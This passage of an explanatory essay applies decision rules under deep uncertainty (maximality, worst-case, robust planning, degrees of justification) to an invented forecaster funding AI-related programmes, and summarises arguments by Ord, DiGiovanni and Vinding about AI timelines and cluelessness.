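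### Choosing with a range

If she isn't sure even of that, she has only her range of 52% to 72%, which includes two thirds. Under the rule of maximality, she prefers one choice to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. L is ahead at 52% and S at 72%, so she has no preference and may choose either. Having no preference is different from being indifferent, because a small improvement to L needn't settle the choice. Adding 0.9 units to both of L's payoffs still leaves S ahead at 72%, by 7.20 to 7.14. Adding a full unit would put L ahead throughout the range.

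The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies this rule to charitable giving, along with the claim that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and impossible to determine. Together, the rule and the claim make it hard to defend many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

She could instead choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That value is 5.20 for S, 6.24 for L and 6.52 for half to each, so she would split the money evenly. If she can divide the money in any proportion, the best split is four ninths to S and five ninths to L, which does 6.67 units of good whether or not AI arrives by 2035. She then needs no forecast, as long as the good done is proportional to the money given.

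Compared with L, the even split improves the worst case by 0.28 but is worth 1.32 less at 52%. If the top of her range were 68%, L's worst case would be 6.56 and she would no longer prefer the even split. The Hurwicz criterion favours L over both alternatives when the best and worst cases have equal weight.

All these rules depend on her list of possibilities. She needs both of her estimates about the catch-all to use expected value with a single number, but only its size to use maximality or the worst-case rule. Under every rule, including the four-ninths split, she also has to know how much good each programme would do after developments she can't describe.

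### Planning without probabilities

Military planners and engineers often leave probabilities out. According to the forum post *How to think about an uncertain future*, the RAND Corporation and the US military began to work this way in the late 1980s. They had hoped computers would help them predict the future, but turned to finding plans that would work whatever happened. The field is now called decision making under deep uncertainty. Deep uncertainty means that analysts can't settle on a model, on probabilities, or on how good the outcomes would be. In robust decision making, they test each plan against many scenarios and look for a plan that rarely fails.

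Suppose the forecaster counts any result below 3 units as a failure and varies two assumptions she had left out of the first table. These payoffs are also invented.

| Scenario | S | L | Half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2035, built by today's leading companies | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| AI by 2035, built by companies that don't exist yet | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| No AI by 2035, and other funders support the new field | 0 | 12 | 6 |
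| No AI by 2035, and other funders abandon it | 0 | 2 | 1 |

S fails in three scenarios, while L fails only when other funders leave. She can try to fix L by holding back a sixth of its money for that case. This requires no probabilities, and L's payoffs might then be 3.3, 3.3, 10 and 5, which all pass.

But she can't tell from the table whether adding the reserve is worthwhile. When AI doesn't arrive by 2035, the reserve lowers the result by 2 units if other funders stay and raises it by 3 if they leave. Even ignoring the small loss when AI arrives early, the reserve helps on average only if the chance that they leave is above 40%. When she set the failure line at 3 and gave each scenario its own row, she implicitly made part of the judgment that she would have made openly by assigning a probability.

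She also cannot test a plan against a scenario nobody has written down, but she can prepare for damage without knowing its cause. Other funders might abandon the field because of a stock market crash, a scandal, or something she has never imagined, and the reserve helps in each case. *How to think about an uncertain future* reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, banks mostly stopped estimating how likely each risk was and instead asked how badly it would hurt them if it happened. This focus on damage seems the most useful part of the approach for someone worried about unlisted developments.

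Planners of this kind also prefer to prepare and adapt, deciding in advance what news would make them change course. The forecaster can work out when it is worth delaying a grant to wait for news. If next year's models will move her probability from 60% to either 65% or 40%, she would choose L in both cases and gains nothing by waiting. If they are equally likely to move it to 75% or 45%, she would choose S after the first result, for 7.5 units, and L after the second, for 8.4. The average is 7.95, compared with 7.2 for choosing L now, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 0.75 units.

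### Ord's case for a spread of work

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should plan for a very wide range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years from now.

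Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must think that most of the others are badly wrong. He adds that the experts' own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord wrote this before November, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. The argument from disagreement has also weakened, because forecasters who expected slow progress have scored worse on the questions that can be checked so far. Their forecasts should therefore get less weight, but that record is hardly a reason to ignore them.

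Ord warns against two misuses of the uncertainty. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't assume it won't erupt just because experts say it might not. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear, because by then only crude responses will be left. Ord wants the wider world to do more to guard against an early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may focus too much on early arrival and neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results.

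Ord's example is a book, which needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If half of the invented forecaster's 60% falls before the end of 2030 and she spreads the rest evenly, she gives arrival by the end of 2031 a 36% chance, and the book keeps 64% of its value. It can still be the best use of an author's time if it is worth twice as much as the next best project. But Ord also notes that work on AI safety probably does more good now, while few people are doing it.

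He applies the argument mainly to a community's whole portfolio of work. In the two-programme example, expected value alone doesn't favour splitting the money, because at a probability of 60% every dollar does more good in L. But suppose returns diminish, so that a programme needs four times the money to do twice the good. At 60% the forecaster should then give S 41% of the money, and the best share varies only from 31% at a probability of 52% to 57% at 72%. Giving S 41% loses her less than 1.5% of the achievable value anywhere in that range. Her inability to settle on one probability therefore matters much less when she can divide the money.

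Readers who commented on Ord's essay mostly accepted the wide range but disputed what follows from it. One gave a 50% chance to the full automation of AI research within five years and thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. This reader argued that early scenarios are more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. The reader also argued that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early. This last point could decide the forecaster's choice. At 60%, S equals L if S is worth 3 units when AI doesn't arrive by 2035, whereas the table gives it 0.

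Another reader denied that people working on AI risk are prepared for an early arrival at all, since so few of them try to slow development. A third complained that Ord's example milestones are vague and differ a lot from one another, and expected people to disagree for years about whether AI had become able to take over from humanity. Ord replied that even with a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to forecast how it relates to the deadline they care about.

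### When the payoffs are unknown too

So far we have assumed that S is worth 10 units if AI arrives by 2035, whatever brings it about. But S is designed for today's systems, and an unlisted development might make those systems irrelevant. If S achieves nothing whenever something unlisted decides the date, its expected value is 5.20 across the whole range. L is worth at least 6.24, so it is now clearly the better choice for her. If L also achieves nothing in those cases, it is still slightly better than S, at 5.44. If L does harm in them, at −10 units, its expected value falls to 3.44 and S is better. The payoffs after unlisted developments therefore matter at least as much here as the chance that such developments bring AI early.

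Anthony DiGiovanni generalised this problem in a series of essays in 2025, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) condenses them into a short argument. It concerns impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, they need some reason to expect that they would give it the higher expected value if they could add up all the consequences. They have no such reason when their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. DiGiovanni thinks it always is for consequences on this scale, and concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a justified preference between any two actions.

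In DiGiovanni's method for calculating expected value, an altruist can't list complete possible worlds, only coarse hypotheses such as "misaligned AI takes over", plus a catch-all. The takeover hypothesis covers futures of very different value, and the altruist has no firm basis for weighing them against one another. Each reasonable way of filling in the hypotheses and weighing them gives its own expected value, so an action has an interval of expected values. DiGiovanni then compares actions by maximality.

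He works through the case of AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. In one version of his calculation, the research lowers the chance that rogue AI permanently takes over by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of lasting rule by benevolent humans by 1 point, of rule by malevolent humans by 0.1, and of everything else by 0.9. He gives rogue AI a value of 0.7, malevolent humans −0.2 and everything else 0. The change in total value is then

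−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × b + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0,

where b is the value of a future under benevolent humans. If b is 2, the research improves the future by 0.0058. If b is 0.2, it makes the future worse by 0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both values defensible, since nobody knows how such people would treat other minds or what they would do with the rest of the universe. Someone who is sure that b is above 1.42 can reject this particular example, but would still have to defend the estimated changes in probability, which he also varies.

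DiGiovanni rejects the reply that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing the balance is no reason to think it is exactly even. Discovering a new harm should also change one's view of what else remains undiscovered, and that change may not leave the balance even. He points to past discoveries of this kind. For example, early warnings about the dangers of AI looked plainly good but may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it.

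His conclusion still allows that people can have reasons to be honest or to look after their families. It also allows them to judge ordinary actions by their nearby effects, because they understand how those effects come about and have long experience of them.

### Best guesses and degrees of justification

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) invited essays in reply and offered a special prize of up to $50,000 for one that changed the debate. According to *Results*, the contest received 76 essays, and the judges did not award the special prize because none had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

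One entrant argued that altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities and expected values, even when they can't state them. Everyone faces unawareness. Even someone eating a sandwich can't prove that it won't have some disastrous effect nobody has imagined. People can also have good reasons they can't spell out. For example, mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. Forecasts get gradually harder, from dice to elections to the distant future, with no obvious point at which best guesses become worthless.

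A reader called Arepo made similar points under Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, and added that a credence needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. DiGiovanni repeated his objection that any exact number would be arbitrary. In his summary, he also proposes that best guesses are acceptable only when every reasonable way of filling in the details leads to the same choice. Eating the sandwich meets this condition, but he thinks trying to improve the whole future does not.

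The two sides disagree most clearly about small pieces of evidence. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would make human extinction less likely. In his example, an open letter calling for a pause then grows from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. He doesn't think this person should now favour a pause. The entrant answered that if the number grew faster than expected, the person has learned something and should adjust their best guess slightly. Someone who starts from exactly 50% has to accept this argument. But the mathematicians' record supports trusting only the kinds of guesses that people have eventually been able to check, and nobody has checked a guess about the total effects of a pause.

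*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends relying on simple and robust arguments and otherwise setting the problem aside. DiGiovanni argues that someone still has to explain why following rules of thumb leads to better consequences overall. A commenter on *Cluelessness* argued that if DiGiovanni is right, it makes no difference what one does, so one may as well act as if he is wrong. This treats an action whose expected value runs from −10 to 10 as if it were worth zero. Adding 1 for the chance that he is wrong changes the interval to −9 to 11, which still doesn't show that the action does more good than harm.

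Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, accepted the intervals and rejected maximality. He imagines an action that at worst adds a billionth of a second of torture and at best prevents a group of people from being tortured for life. Under maximality, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer it to doing nothing. Vinding finds this absurd and proposes that one choice can be better justified than another to a degree. If one has the higher expected value under every probability function, the degree is 1. Otherwise it is

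(midpoint of A's interval − midpoint of B's interval) ÷ (half of A's width + half of B's width).

Programme L has a midpoint of 7.04 and a half-width of 0.8, while programme S has a midpoint of 6.20 and a half-width of 1.0. The midpoints differ by 0.84 and the half-widths sum to 1.8, so L is better justified to degree 0.84 ÷ 1.8, or 0.47. Adding 0.9 to L's payoffs raises the degree to 0.97, and adding 0.96 raises it to 1, the point at which L becomes preferable under maximality. Because the degree rises gradually, the forecaster gets a verdict without the sudden jump.

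A judge objected that the sign of the result can flip when the same consequences are added to both choices. Suppose that under four probability functions A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, while B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint (0 against −1). Now add background consequences worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both. A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. B now has the higher midpoint (0 against −1), although the difference between A and B is unchanged under every function. Vinding replied that the overall range of results may legitimately matter, but this is hard to accept for someone who only wants to know which action does more good. The flip can't happen with the forecaster's two programmes as long as she leaves only q open, because both midpoints then lie at a probability of 62%.

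DiGiovanni also worried that, for consequences on the largest scale, the ends of the intervals are too unclear for anyone to tell whether the degree is above or below zero. Vinding's own recommendations are cautious. He favours research that improves such estimates, and building up money and skilled people for later use. DiGiovanni doubts even these, because money and people can also speed up dangerous developments.

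### Choices that need only a date

The forecaster can avoid most of this dispute if her decision depends only on when AI arrives. Suppose the foundation runs a training institute that will close once transformative AI arrives. It can rent classrooms for $100,000 at the start of each year, or pay now for the nine years from 2027 to 2035. With the same assumptions she used for the book, she expects to need the rooms for 6.45 years. Renting by the year would cost $645,000 on average, ignoring interest, so she should pay in advance if the landlord asks for less. If she scales her yearly probabilities to fit the range of 52% to 72%, the average cost lies between $594,000 and $679,000, so she should accept any advance price below $594,000 and reject any above $679,000. She doesn't need to know how AI will arrive, and because she makes every payment before it does, she doesn't need to know what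 a dollar will be worth afterwards.

Someone might know for certain that a campaign for a treaty to halt the training of larger models would lower the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2035 from 60% to 50%. She still couldn't say whether the campaign would do good. Safety researchers might use the extra time well, or secret military projects might overtake more careful companies. An impartial altruist would also have to count effects that continue for centuries, including some that nobody has thought of. Even with a better forecast of the date, the altruist wouldn't know whether the good effects outweigh the bad.

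She can find out which kind of choice she faces by holding the date of transformative AI fixed and asking whether her decision would change if it were developed differently. Her decision would change for the treaty but not for the classrooms. Programmes S and L fall in between, and she can design them to be more like the classrooms. If S funds methods that any developer could use, its value depends less on who builds transformative AI, so a probability for 2035 is more useful for deciding whether to fund it.
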